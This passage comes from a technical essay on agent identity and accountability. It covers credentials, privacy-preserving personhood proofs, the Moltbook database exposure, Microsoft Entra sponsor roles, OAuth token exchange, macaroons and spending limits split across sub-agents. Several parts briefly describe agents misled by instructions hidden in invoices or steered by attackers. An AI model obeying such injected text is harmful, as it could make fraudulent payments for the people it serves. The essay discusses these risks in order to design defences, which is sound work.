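SAGA's guarantees depend on some large assumptions by Syros and colleagues, including that the outside service correctly identifies humans and that nobody has stolen a user's login. A hijacked agent keeps its registration and can still reach everyone who accepts contact from it. If an agent copies itself and shares its keys, the copy has the same identity, so SAGA can limit what the two do but cannot tell them apart. Syros and colleagues also claim that requiring a unique registration for every agent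 prevents Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, but this requirement doesn't limit how many agents one user registers.

### What a valid credential leaves open

Attestation checks an agent's program but not the text the agent reads later, so a purchasing agent misled by an instruction hidden in that text still passes every identity check. Chan and colleagues imagine a trusted third party that reads the session as it runs, looks for injected instructions and adds a certificate to the agent's ID if it finds none. The third party would see everything the agent had read, and its certificate would be reliable only if it detected injections reliably. Even a correct certificate could be out of date as soon as the agent opened the next invoice.

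Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't show that its instructions are sensible. A company can issue a valid credential to an agent that it has told to pay invoices without comparing them with orders. Including a fingerprint of the configuration in the attestation would show that nobody had changed those instructions since the last review, but not that the reviewer was right to approve them.

The model is even harder to verify. A company that runs its own model can take a fingerprint of the model's files and add it to the attestation entry. But most agents send their text to a model on another company's machines. The purchasing company can attest the program that sends the text, but normally has to take the developer's word for which model answers. The model's name is a poor guide because it can cover several versions. Chan and colleagues found that OpenAI had released new versions of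 GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating its system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have described an older version. South wants agents' identities to include the model and its version, which would help a service judge risk. A signature on those fields would show who filled them in, but not whether they are accurate and current.

### A real person, without a name

A self-employed builder sends an agent to order £4,200 of timber on credit from a supplier that doesn't know her. The supplier wants to know that a real person will take responsibility for the order. The builder would rather not give her name and home address to every merchant her agent asks for a price. SAGA would not suit her, because its identifiers contain the user's email address, as in `alice@company.com:calendar_agent`.

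Selective disclosure would let her reveal one fact at a time. Her bank could issue a credential with her name, address, date of birth and a statement that it has checked her identity. The bank combines each item with a random value, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. Her agent sends the supplier the signed list but reveals only the statement about the identity check and its random value. The supplier recalculates that one hash and finds it on the list. Without the random values, the supplier could hash every plausible date of birth until one matched. The SD-JWT format, which SpruceID supports, works this way.

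This hides her name but does not stop tracking. The bank's signature on the list is unique, so two merchants who compare signatures can see that they dealt with the same customer. To prevent this, the bank could issue her a batch of single-use credentials. Alternatively, her software could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that she holds a valid signature without revealing it. South considers such methods promising but says that fitting them into existing standards and regulations remains a significant challenge.

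A merchant may still need to recognise a returning customer, if only to refuse her after an unpaid bill. Her software can make this possible by keeping a secret k and calculating a separate pseudonym for each merchant s, P<sub>s</sub> = H(k, s), where H is a hash function. Each merchant always sees the same pseudonym for her, but different merchants cannot link the pseudonyms they see. She must also prove that k is the secret tied to her credential, because otherwise she could choose a new k after every unpaid bill.

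She could do the same with any number of credentials, so the merchant also needs a limit on credentials per person. Personhood credentials provide this limit because the issuer gives each person no more than one. The holder can prove that she is a real person without revealing which one. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, suggest combining such credentials with a user's signed delegation to an agent. Online spaces for people could then admit agents that act for verified humans. Since all of one person's agents would share a pseudonym at each service, the service could also count them and refuse any over its limit.

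But knowing that the builder is real doesn't make her answerable. If she never pays, a merchant who knows only her pseudonym can refuse her next order but can't send her a bill. Somebody, such as her bank, has to hold the link between the pseudonym and her name and release it under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that in some cases only government authorities should see a user's identity. Her anonymity then depends on whoever holds the link, and Chan and colleagues warn that a thief might steal such records or an overreaching government might demand them. For small sums a deposit avoids the problem, because the merchant can claim the money without learning her name.

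Several privacy objections remain. Chan and colleagues compare agent IDs to the cookies that track people across websites. An agent that runs for months could reveal a great deal about its user, and advertisers or political campaigners could then try to steer the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users. Separate pseudonyms address much of this, but they fail once the agent gives two merchants the same delivery address.

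Checking for revoked credentials can also let the bank track where the builder shops, if the merchant has to ask the bank whether each credential is still valid. SpruceID recommends that the bank instead publish a status list with one bit for each credential. The merchant downloads the whole list and looks up the relevant position. A list for 100,000 credentials takes up only 12.5 kilobytes. However, the position is a unique number that could also be used for tracking, so each credential in a single-use batch needs its own position.

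The hardest objection to answer seems to be that services will demand more and more identification. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach extra information to IDs, and worry that services will use it to rank people and unfairly turn some away. South foresees a web with two tiers, in which identified agents get in and anonymous ones face restrictions. The usual reply is to require IDs only where the stakes are high, but that limit has to come from policy, because the cryptography works just as well for a shop that demands proof of personhood before showing its prices.

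Personhood credentials also have weaknesses. Someone with no use for a credential may sell or lend it. Chan and colleagues note that people may hesitate to lend an ID to a borrower who could ruin its reputation, but this deters only those who expect to need the ID themselves. A single issuer would be powerful and might exclude people without the right documents. Having several issuers reduces both problems, but a person could then collect a credential from each instead of being limited to one.

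### Moltbook and its 88 agents per owner

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, is an example of a weak link between an agent and a person. It opened on 28 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. A person gave an agent a sign-up link, and the agent registered itself. Three days after the site opened, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database.

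Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. That figure counts registrations, and TechRadar mentions two independent studies that found far fewer active agents. It is also an average. Nothing limited how fast anyone could register agents, so a few people running simple scripts could have created most of them while a typical owner had one. The 17,000 owners are account records with details such as email addresses and X handles, so if some people had several accounts, there were fewer humans than Wiz's wording implies.

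Moltbook also had no way to verify whether an "agent" was an AI. Wiz showed that a person could publish an agent's post with an ordinary web request. Fortune (2026) quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz, who concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The registration figures support his claim about fleets but don't show how many posts people wrote themselves.

The exposed database contained the secret keys that agents used to log in, so anyone who copied a key could post as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* notes that weak verification and exposed keys together made impersonation possible on a large scale. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz reported the first, and it later reset the keys. The reset gave owners back control of their agents but could not show who had written the earlier posts.

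Better credentials would have prevented some of this. If each agent had signed its posts with a private key, the database would have needed to store only public keys, which are useless to a thief. Personhood credentials that limited each person to five agents would have capped 17,000 people at 85,000 agents. Neither measure would have shown that an AI wrote a given post, since an owner who controls an agent's key can sign anything with it.

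Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported that Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March. In a post quoted by The Decoder, Meta's Vishal Shah praised Moltbook's registry, "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Within days, new terms made users solely responsible for what their agents did, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook*. People still signed up through an X account, which someone can open under a false name.

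## What does a human sponsor do?

Companies expect a sponsor to judge whether an agent still has a job to do, request the access it needs and switch it off if it misbehaves, though an agent's record can name someone who does none of this. Microsoft documents these duties in unusual detail for Entra Agent ID, the part of its Entra identity service that gives AI agents their own accounts. Entra Agent ID is generally available, but some of the features that support sponsors are still in preview.

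### Blueprints, identities and user accounts

Entra stores an agent as several linked records. A blueprint is a template for one kind of agent. Software uses it to create agent identities, the accounts individual agents use to prove who they are. The purchasing company might keep one blueprint for purchasing agents and create two identities from it, one for its London office and one for its Leeds office. According to Microsoft, a new identity starts with limited permissions, some inherited from the blueprint, and can then be given access of its own. Semperis, which sells identity-security software, says that a policy set on a blueprint covers every identity created from it, and that disabling the blueprint disables them all.

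Some services work only with user accounts, so an agent may need one as well. For instance, Microsoft requires one for agents that read data in Dataverse, its database service for business applications. The account can also give the agent a mailbox. Entra's audit logs show anything the agent does through this account as a user's activity, and Microsoft tells administrators to look up the account's ID to find out whether the user was an agent.

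Another record, the blueprint principal, represents a blueprint in a particular company's directory. If a company buys an agent from a software firm, the firm keeps the blueprint, and the company gets a blueprint principal that can create agent identities in the company's directory.

### What each role can do

Besides a sponsor and an owner, an agent in Entra can have a manager, the person to whom it reports in the organisation chart. Microsoft gives the three roles different powers:

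| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory for an agent identity | Yes | No | No |
| Who can hold the role | People and some kinds of group | People and software accounts | One person |
| Change credentials and settings | No | Yes | No |
| Request access for the agent | Yes | Yes | For its user account only |
| Change the sponsors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
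| Re-enable it | No | Yes | No |
| Delete it recoverably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Restore it or delete it for good | No | Yes | No |

Microsoft's documentation has been inconsistent about whether a sponsor can re-enable a disabled agent. One list of a sponsor's powers includes this, while another passage reserves it for owners. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the documentation, records a correction under which a sponsor has to ask an owner or administrator to switch the agent back on. This seems the right rule, because restarting an agent safely takes somebody who can find out what went wrong. A head of purchasing who suspects fraud can still stop the agent without waiting for the IT department, and a mistaken stop delays payments by a few hours. Disabling an agent stops Entra from issuing it new tokens, though a token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires.

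None of the three roles automatically includes the right to approve access. The company names the approvers in the policy for each set of permissions. Microsoft mentions sponsors who "request, approve, and renew" access, so a company can evidently let one person do all three. That would be unwise for payments, because sponsors would be approving their own requests.

### When an agent must have a sponsor

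As of September 2026, Microsoft requires at least one sponsor when somebody creates an agent identity or a blueprint. Blueprint principals don't need a sponsor at creation, and an agent's user account never needs one. The same rule was already in force in May.

Older pages suggested that an agent could start work without a sponsor. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2025), a record of edits to the manual, shows wording from December 2025 under which administrators could assign sponsors "after creation", and Microsoft's overview of agent governance still had that sentence in April 2026. The older wording does not strictly contradict the newer version, since an administrator can always add a second sponsor later. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* warns that some existing agents may not have sponsors yet.

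### One agent from creation to retirement

Suppose a developer in the IT department creates the London purchasing agent in March and names the head of purchasing as its sponsor. If the developer had left the sponsor field empty, Entra would have made the developer the sponsor, because the request came from that login. Microsoft doesn't automatically make administrators sponsors, so that they don't end up responsible for every agent they set up. When a program creates the identity with no user signed in, the program has to supply a sponsor.

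The agent now needs to read purchase orders. In Microsoft Entra, it can get access through an access package, a bundle of permissions with rules about who may request it, who approves it and how long it lasts. A package can include membership of security groups, permission to use an application's programming interface, and Entra administrative roles. The head of purchasing requests the package, gives the reason ("to match supplier invoices with orders") and asks for access until the end of September. The finance director approves, and the agent receives access with fixed start and end dates, as *Agent Access Packages* (2026) describes. The agent could also have sent the request itself, through software, or an administrator could have assigned the package directly.

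The agent's access to purchase orders lasts six months, while the token for the £4,200 invoice lasts ten minutes. Until September, that access is a standing permission, even though it has an end date. An access package can sensibly set the outer limit of what the agent may do, but each payment needs a separate decision.

As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses its access on the end date. This is the best feature of the arrangement, because a sponsor who has stopped paying attention cannot accidentally extend the access. The arrangement covers only access that comes through packages. According to Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments*, permissions an administrator assigns directly have no expiry or approval step.

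Renewing an agent's access does not show that the company still needs the agent. In an online question session in May, Microsoft (2026) told customers that they could require sponsors or owners to confirm this need periodically, but would have to handle the reviews manually for the time being. Microsoft has since published a preview of policies that require regular reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. If an agent does not meet them, Entra acts against it after a grace period. A sponsor can still confirm that an agent is needed without looking at what it has been doing.

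In September the head of purchasing resigns. Microsoft's overview says that sponsorship passes automatically to the leaver's manager, in this case the finance director, but according to the technical documentation an administrator has to set up the transfer first. The administrator does this by adding a task to a lifecycle workflow, a series of steps that Entra carries out when an employee changes jobs or leaves. According to Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*, the task looks up the leaver's manager, finds every agent identity the leaver sponsors, adds the manager as a sponsor and removes the leaver. It can't run if the leaver's directory entry doesn't list a manager.

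Telling the finance director about the transfer is a separate task. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without these workflows the sponsorship passes to the manager without notification. The agent keeps its permissions, and the manager doesn't know they are now responsible for it. Simform, a software consultancy, concludes from the documentation that without a workflow there is no transfer, so the record still names a former employee. The technical pages fit Simform's reading better. In both cases, the company has an agent that nobody is looking after.

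Microsoft's sample notification email tells the manager that they "have taken over" a colleague's sponsorships, but it doesn't list the agents or ask for a reply. The finance director would have to open Entra to learn that the purchasing agent is one of them.

An agent can also pass to the wrong person when its sponsor changes jobs inside the company. Suppose the head of purchasing moves to marketing instead of resigning. If the personnel department updates the directory before the workflow runs, the workflow will identify the head of marketing as the sponsor's manager and make that person responsible for an agent that pays suppliers.

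The following year the company replaces its purchasing system and no longer needs the agent. The new sponsor deletes the agent's identity, which an owner can still restore or permanently remove. Any linked user account can't sign in, but it stays in the directory because Microsoft leaves administrators to delete it by hand.

Doing this in the wrong order is more dangerous. If somebody disables an agent's user account but leaves the agent identity active, the mailbox stops working and the agent looks retired, but it can still get tokens and use its other permissions. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft systems, checks customers' directories for agents in this state.

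### How other platforms assign responsibility

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which ordinary employees use to build agents, has a simpler model than Entra as a whole. It creates an Entra identity for each new agent and makes the agent's owner its sponsor. "Owner" here normally means the employee who built the agent, not a technical administrator.

This improves in one respect on Copilot Studio's older practice, which gave each agent an ordinary application account and made the builder an owner who could create new credentials. A sponsor can't create credentials. With the new identities, nobody in the customer's company, including administrators, can produce a token for the agent, because Microsoft controls the blueprint and the keys. A disgruntled builder therefore can't leave with the agent's credentials, though the company has to trust Microsoft to protect them. Microsoft began moving older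 agents to the new identities automatically in September 2026.

Other Microsoft tools assign identities differently. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for professional developers, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, and an agent gets its own only when somebody publishes it. A sponsor who disables the shared identity stops every unpublished agent in the project. Agents from Agent Builder, a simpler tool inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, have no Entra identity, so Entra records no sponsor for them.

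*Transfer Responsibilities*, from the identity vendor EmpowerID, describes a workflow that moves everything a person is responsible for to somebody else in one operation. The workflow is for resources in general, not specifically for agents, and can be set to pass everything to the person's manager automatically. EmpowerID intends it for people who leave, change departments or take extended leave. Microsoft offers its sponsor tasks only in workflows for employees who move or leave, so they would not cover a head of purchasing on six months' parental leave. A second sponsor would fill the gap, but somebody would have to remember to add one.

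### When nobody chose the sponsor

Making the creator the default sponsor has a clear advantage because the creator knows what the agent is for. The creator may be the best sponsor for a draft that nobody else uses. Microsoft expects creators to sponsor unpublished agents, and published agents to be sponsored by the teams that use them. The sponsor should therefore change when an agent goes into wider use. But publishing an agent doesn't itself replace the sponsor, so the creator can easily remain in the role.

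For the purchasing agent, the default would put the developer in charge of a business decision. The developer can say whether the agent works but probably not whether the company still wants it to pay invoices. The owner and sponsor roles are also no longer separate when the same developer fills both. A company can also let any employee create blueprints, so a junior employee trying out the feature may become the sponsor of a whole class of agents.

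Simform found no documented Copilot Studio setting that lets a company choose a different default sponsor. It also points out that Copilot Studio creates the identity before anyone publishes or reviews the agent. The directory can therefore fill up with draft agents whose named human sponsors have forgotten them.

An orphaned agent is one with no responsible person. Simform describes a finance manager who builds an agent in March to reconcile accounts and leaves in September. Nobody has set up a transfer workflow, or the manager field in her directory entry is blank because her boss left in June. HR disables her account, but the agent keeps running with her as its sponsor. According to Simform, Entra does not automatically respond when a sponsor's account is disabled.

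Requiring every agent to have a sponsor at creation can't prevent this, since the agent had one. The company needs a check that runs afterwards, such as a simple script that compares all sponsors with the list of current employees every night. It could also automatically disable any agent whose only sponsor has left and hasn't been replaced within, say, fourteen days.

Microsoft's inactivity policy, which is in preview, helps with idle agents. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, it warns an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would clear out forgotten drafts but miss the finance manager's agent, which reconciles accounts every month. An orphaned agent that is still working does more harm than one that has stopped. The warnings also go to owners, and an agent need not have an owner, although administrators can name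 other recipients.

Expiring access does more to limit an agent whose sponsor has gone. If all its access came through packages, the agent would gradually lose its permissions because nobody would answer the expiry notices. However, permissions that it inherits from its blueprint don't depend on the package, and the agent can request access again itself. An approver who sees a familiar agent ask for its usual access may well agree without noticing that its sponsor has gone.

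### A group as sponsor, and a sponsor with hundreds of agents

Naming a group as a sponsor avoids dependence on one employee. If the whole purchasing team is the sponsor, the agent still has a sponsor when the head of purchasing resigns, and someone can disable it while others are on holiday. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for each agent identity, including at most five groups. Only some kinds of group qualify, such as dynamic groups, whose membership follows a rule like "everyone in the purchasing department".

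When a group is the sponsor, every member has a sponsor's full rights. In a team of forty, any member could disable the purchasing agent, delete it or change its sponsors. The more common problem is that nobody acts, because each member assumes a colleague has read the expiry notice. A group can also remain the recorded sponsor after a reorganisation removes its last member.

Another weakness is that Entra can take up to 24 hours after a change to a dynamic group to recognise a new member's rights as sponsor, according to Microsoft. A manager who joins the purchasing team during an incident might not be able to stop the agent until the next day. It seems better to name one person as the main sponsor and use the group as a backup, so that somebody knows they are responsible for the reviews.

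The opposite problem is one person sponsoring too many agents. Microsoft limits how many sponsors an agent can have, but limiting how many agents a person can sponsor would improve reviews more. Suppose one person sponsors 300 agents and spends ten minutes reviewing each one every quarter. The reviews would take 200 hours a year, or five working weeks. In practice, the sponsor will spend a few seconds on each agent and click through the review like any other prompt.

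These numbers are plausible. According to Simform, Microsoft told investors that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, had nearly 40 million registered agents from tens of thousands of companies two months after launch. That is an average of about 440 to 2,000 agents per company, depending on whether "tens of thousands" means 90,000 or 20,000. Many are probably trivial or abandoned, but someone has to check each agent to find out.

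Automatic transfer makes the pile-up worse over time. When a sponsor leaves, their agents pass to their manager, who knows less about them and has less time. After three resignations, the finance director may be sponsoring every agent the department has built. Microsoft intends the email to give the manager a chance to choose a different employee, and a company should require the manager to make a choice at that point. It could also set its own limit on agents per sponsor, with a much lower one for agents that can move money.

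### Agents that live for seconds

The helper that reads one contract and stops after twenty seconds fits badly into this process, because it has no long-term purpose to review and would be gone before anybody approved its access package. Giving each helper its own Entra identity, as if it were an employee, would also fill the company's directory. A directory holds 50,000 objects by default, or usually 300,000 once the company has verified its web domain, and Microsoft lets agent identities and all other objects together use at most 95 per cent of that. If the purchasing agent started 2,000 helpers a day and nobody deleted the old identities, the helpers alone would reach the higher limit in about 142 days. After that, employees who tried to build an agent in Copilot Studio would get an error.

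Platforms from other vendors would reach a limit much sooner. Microsoft allows them only 250 identities per blueprint when they create identities without a signed-in user. At a steady rate of 2,000 a day, they would reach that limit in three hours.

Software could delete each identity as soon as its helper stops, which would keep the count down, but Entra is not well suited to creating and deleting identities that quickly. Microsoft warns that a request can fail when software creates one record and immediately uses it to create the next, and it advises retrying after increasingly long waits. A helper that runs for only twenty seconds might spend much of that time waiting for its identity. The head of purchasing would also become the sponsor of 2,000 new agents a day, too many to form an opinion about any of them.

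A long-lived blueprint can deal with most of this objection. The sponsor is assigned to the blueprint, the configured purchasing agent has one identity, and the helpers run as numbered sessions under that identity with short-lived tokens. The directory then gains one entry instead of thousands, and the head of purchasing reviews the kind of work the helpers do, which a person can judge.

Sharing an identity among helpers gives up some control. Entra can disable the identity or the whole blueprint but not a single session, so the company's own software has to be able to stop one misled helper. A helper that only reads contracts also gets the shared identity's permission to pay invoices. If that matters, the company can create a second identity called "contract reader" for all helpers of that type, with access to contracts only. Whether a group of agents needs a separate identity depends mainly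 on whether it needs different permissions or a different sponsor, and little on how long each copy runs.

The blueprint's sponsor can leave too. Microsoft says its new workflows reassign sponsors for both blueprints and identities, but it mentions only identities when describing the transfer task. A company that relies on the blueprint should test whether the workflows reassign its sponsor before that person resigns.

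Sponsorship is weakest for agents bought from another company. The lasting record of such an agent in the buyer's directory is the blueprint principal, the only part of the template that needs no sponsor at creation. Each agent identity still needs a sponsor, but the agent creates its identities itself after an employee agrees to install it. If it does so with no user signed in, the seller's software has to name the responsible person at the buyer's company. A buyer that wants one of its own employees to be responsible for every short-lived copy has to add that person to the blueprint principal manually.

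## How can an action be traced to a person through several agents?

An auditor who finds a suspicious payment has to trace it to the people behind it. If one agent made the payment under its own name, a single log entry may be enough. If the agent instead passed the job to another agent, the auditor needs a record of the handover, which exists only if someone built the system to keep one.

### Two log entries for one payment

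The payment system might log the purchasing agent's payment in either of these ways:

```
10:04  pay £4,200 to supplier 208   user=clerk-17
10:04  pay £4,200 to supplier 208   user=clerk-17   agent=purchasing-agent
```

The first entry is typical of impersonation. The agent used the clerk's password, or a token that looked just like hers, so the auditor can't tell whether the clerk made the payment herself. The clerk gets the blame if the agent misread the invoice, but if she committed fraud, she can say the agent did it and the auditor can't use the log to disprove it. Under delegation, the agent acts for the clerk under its own identity, and the system records both identities, as in the second entry.

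Delegation also lets the payment system apply different rules to the clerk and her agent. It might let her release £5,000 in person but only £1,000 through an agent. With impersonation, the system can't enforce the lower limit because the agent's requests look the same as the clerk's.

In the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, and that agents should prove what the user has allowed while staying distinguishable from the user. Existing OAuth methods do this fairly well when the user is present and one organisation controls all the systems. South finds them weaker when an agent works across organisations, continues after the user has left, serves several people at once or passes work to other agents.

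### Token exchange and nested actors

Suppose the purchasing agent still checks invoices, but a payment agent run by the finance department now sends the money. The usual OAuth method for such a handover is Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a standard from 2020. A program gives the authorisation server a token it has received and asks for a new one to use with the next service.

The purchasing agent starts with a token that identifies the clerk as the user and itself as the agent acting for her. It sends this token to the payment agent with the request to pay. The payment agent then sends the authorisation server two things: the token it has just received, as the `subject_token`, and proof of its own identity, as the `actor_token`. If the company's rules allow the handover, the server issues a new token for the payment system. Its main contents might look like this:

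```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) field identifies the user the work is done for. The `act` (actor) field identifies the agent acting now. An `act` inside another `act` identifies an earlier agent, so the most recent agent comes first. From this token the auditor can see that the payment agent made the payment, that it got the job from the purchasing agent, and that both were working for the clerk.

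A token can also contain a `may_act` field, which identifies who may act for the user. In the clerk's original token, this field could list only the purchasing agent, so another program couldn't exchange a stolen copy under its own name.

Under the standard, a service that decides on access may consider the user and the current agent, but the earlier agents nested in the token are listed for information only. If the company discovers that an attacker has been steering the purchasing agent, the authorisation server has to refuse the exchange, since the payment system isn't supposed to refuse a token because of an earlier agent in the chain. The agents don't sign their own entries, so anyone reading the chain has to trust the server to have recorded it correctly. If the payment agent uses a token it was given instead of exchanging it for a new one, its name never appears in the chain.

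The standard also permits impersonation. A server can issue a new token with the clerk in `sub` and no `act` field, so a company can't assume that a system that uses token exchange records its agents.

### Where the sponsor goes

The token above does not name the head of purchasing, who sponsors the purchasing agent, because the standard fields cover only the user and the acting agents. The payment agent probably has a different sponsor, perhaps the finance director, so one sponsor field for the whole token would not be enough.

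The company could add its own `sponsor` field beside each agent's name. Every service that reads the token would then have to interpret the field correctly, which is manageable within one company, but outside services are unlikely to support it. The token would also send employees' names to services that don't need them.

A simpler method is to leave sponsors out of the token and look them up in the company's directory, but sponsors can change after a payment. If the head of purchasing resigned in September and the finance director took over as sponsor, an auditor who looks up the agent in October will find the finance director, who had nothing to do with the agent when it made the payment. The company needs to copy both sponsors into the log when the agent makes the payment, or keep a dated history of sponsorships. Copying them seems safer, because the auditor can read the entry without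 relying on a second system.

### A delegation signed by the user

In January 2025 South and colleagues proposed a design in which the user's own authorisation travels with the agent. They want an outside service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. Their design uses three tokens:

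- The user token comes from the service where the user logs in and identifies the person.
- The agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token links the other two. In it, the user authorises that agent to do certain things under stated conditions.

For the invoice, the clerk's delegation token would authorise the purchasing agent to pay one supplier up to £4,200. Its signature ties the permission to the clerk, so the token is better evidence than an `act` field, which relies only on the authorisation server's record of what she allowed.

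The agent token is also meant to keep services from misjudging what an agent can do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a medical portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had the doctor's abilities and gives it all of the patient's records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the token had shown that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have requested that a human review the recording.

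An action can be traced to a person only as reliably as the user's login identifies them. South and colleagues allow the delegation to rest on an email account, a stronger digital identity or an account inside an organisation. An email account may be enough for a calendar, but anyone can open one under a false name. The design also identifies only the delegating user, so the company would have to record the sponsor, the head of purchasing, separately.

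Even a properly signed delegation can be vague about what the user wanted. South notes in the OpenID Foundation paper that clicking a button in ordinary software is a clear and auditable expression of intent. But if a clerk forwards a long email thread to an agent with the words "please deal with this", the agent has to work out what she has authorised. If it then makes a payment, an auditor can prove that she delegated something, but may have to argue about whether that included the payment.

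### Drafts that would extend the chain

Several IETF proposals address parts of this problem. Transaction Tokens are meant for a request that passes through many services inside one organisation. When the request first arrives, the system creates a short-lived signed token containing the user's identity and the details of the request, and each service passes it on. The payment agent would then receive an amount and account number that the purchasing agent couldn't alter without being detected.

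The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant is for services that belong to different companies but accept the same login system. The login system signs a statement about the user, and the authorisation server of the company receiving the request exchanges that statement for its own token. Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments, or WIMSE, covers how running programs identify themselves when they call one another across systems.

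In late August 2026, NIST described WIMSE and the identity assertion grant as emerging standards and said work was still under way on using Transaction Tokens to carry authorisation through chains of people and agents. A company can build on these drafts, but it may have to redo the work when they change. Token exchange is already a finished standard, which is a good reason to start with it despite its gaps.

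In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei doubt that adding more tokens is the right approach. In their example, a coding agent asks a ticketing agent to do something for a developer. Each handover needs another nested token, and a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, even if the agent's situation changes. Ibrahim and Li propose keeping delegations in a live graph that the system checks at each request. One delegation might expire in ten seconds, and another might apply only while the agent runs on secure hardware or inside the company's network.

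Ibrahim and Li's method adds delegation checks to a company's existing access rules without rewriting them. An agent can open a document only if the existing rules allow it and a valid delegation covers it. They support the method with formal proofs and with speed tests on large artificial sets of access rules. The objection that a token's contents are fixed matters less when the token lasts five minutes, but the live graph works better when somebody needs to withdraw a delegation. However, every service must be able to reach the graph, which a supplier in another country normally can't do.

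### A £5,000 limit that becomes £4,200

Attenuation is the rule that authority can only shrink when one party passes it on. If the clerk lets the purchasing agent spend up to £5,000, and the purchasing agent gives the payment agent a limit of £4,200, the payment agent may pass on £4,200 or less. It can't restore the £5,000, even though the clerk originally allowed that much. With successive limits L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub>, …, L<sub>n</sub>, the last agent can spend at most

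min(L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub>, …, L<sub>n</sub>)

in one payment. The same rule applies to other conditions. A grant for one supplier can't become a grant for two, and a ten-minute grant can't become an hour.

An authorisation server can enforce this at each exchange by comparing the new request with the old token. A macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, enforces it without asking a server. It consists of an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature. The signature comes from a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with the key can calculate. The payment system holds a secret key k, and the signatures develop like this:

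s<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(k, identifier)

s<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>0</sub>, "amount at most £5,000")

s<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(s<sub>1</sub>, "amount at most £4,200")

The purchasing agent holds a macaroon with the signature s<sub>1</sub>. To pass on less authority, it adds the £4,200 condition, uses s<sub>1</sub> as the key to calculate s<sub>2</sub>, and gives the payment agent the new macaroon, which contains s<sub>2</sub> but not s<sub>1</sub>. The payment agent can't remove the condition because it would need s<sub>1</sub>, which it can't calculate from s<sub>2</sub>. Adding "amount at most £9,000" wouldn't raise the limit, because the payment system checks every condition, including the £4,200 one. The payment system starts from k, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the macaroon's signature.

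Macaroons enforce limits well, but they are poor evidence of who did what. Anyone who holds one can add a condition, and the signature doesn't show who added it. The payment system also knows k, so it could have produced the whole macaroon itself. If the clerk's company and a separate payment firm went to court, neither could use the macaroon to prove that the other was lying.

Public-key signatures can fix this, because each agent signs with a private key that nobody else holds. Zhou and Zhang describe AIP, a research protocol that uses signed credentials to bind delegated authority to specific invocations. In such a scheme, the purchasing agent would sign a statement authorising the payment agent to make one payment of up to £4,200. The payment system would follow the signatures back to the clerk's grant and refuse the payment if any step granted more authority than the one before it. An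 auditor could later repeat the check without any secret key.

Neither method checks whether the initial permissions were sensible. Zhou and Zhang mention CAPMAS, which uses macaroons but selects the initial permissions by how well their meaning matches the task. If that selection mistakenly includes payroll access, every later agent may receive it too, even if attenuation works correctly.

### Three sub-agents with £4,200 each

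Attenuation applies along a single line of handovers, and agents often divide work among several helpers at once. Suppose the purchasing agent has its £5,000 limit and starts three sub-agents to clear a pile of invoices. It gives each a token for one payment of up to £4,200. Every token is narrower than the one it came from, so every check succeeds, yet together the three can spend

3 × £4,200 = £12,600.

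With ten sub-agents, the total would be £42,000, even though every signature would be genuine and no limit would have been raised. The £5,000 limit applied to each payment, although the clerk probably thought it applied to the whole job.

One remedy is to divide the budget. If the purchasing agent gives each of five sub-agents a single-use token for £1,000, they can't spend more than £5,000 between them, and nobody has to keep a running total. But then no sub-agent could pay the £4,200 invoice, even if the other four spent nothing.

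Alternatively, the authorisation server can keep a shared counter. It records £5,000 for the task, subtracts £4,200 when it approves the first payment and refuses a second payment above the remaining £800. The server must process requests one at a time. If two sub-agents each request £4,200 at the same moment and the server reads the balance for both before updating it, it approves £8,400. Zhou and Zhang note that Bounded Agents, the system that keeps a session's history and budget, also depends on this. Its guarantee about combined actions assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on requests one by one. The server should also keep money reserved when a payment's outcome is unknown, because the payment may have gone through.

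Information accumulates in the same way. One sub-agent might be allowed to read suppliers' names, another their prices and a third the dates of contract renewals. Together, their answers could reveal a negotiating position that can't be inferred from any single file. Surapani and colleagues list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. A budget for information is harder to design than one for money because information can't simply be subtracted from a total.

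### Withdrawing one link

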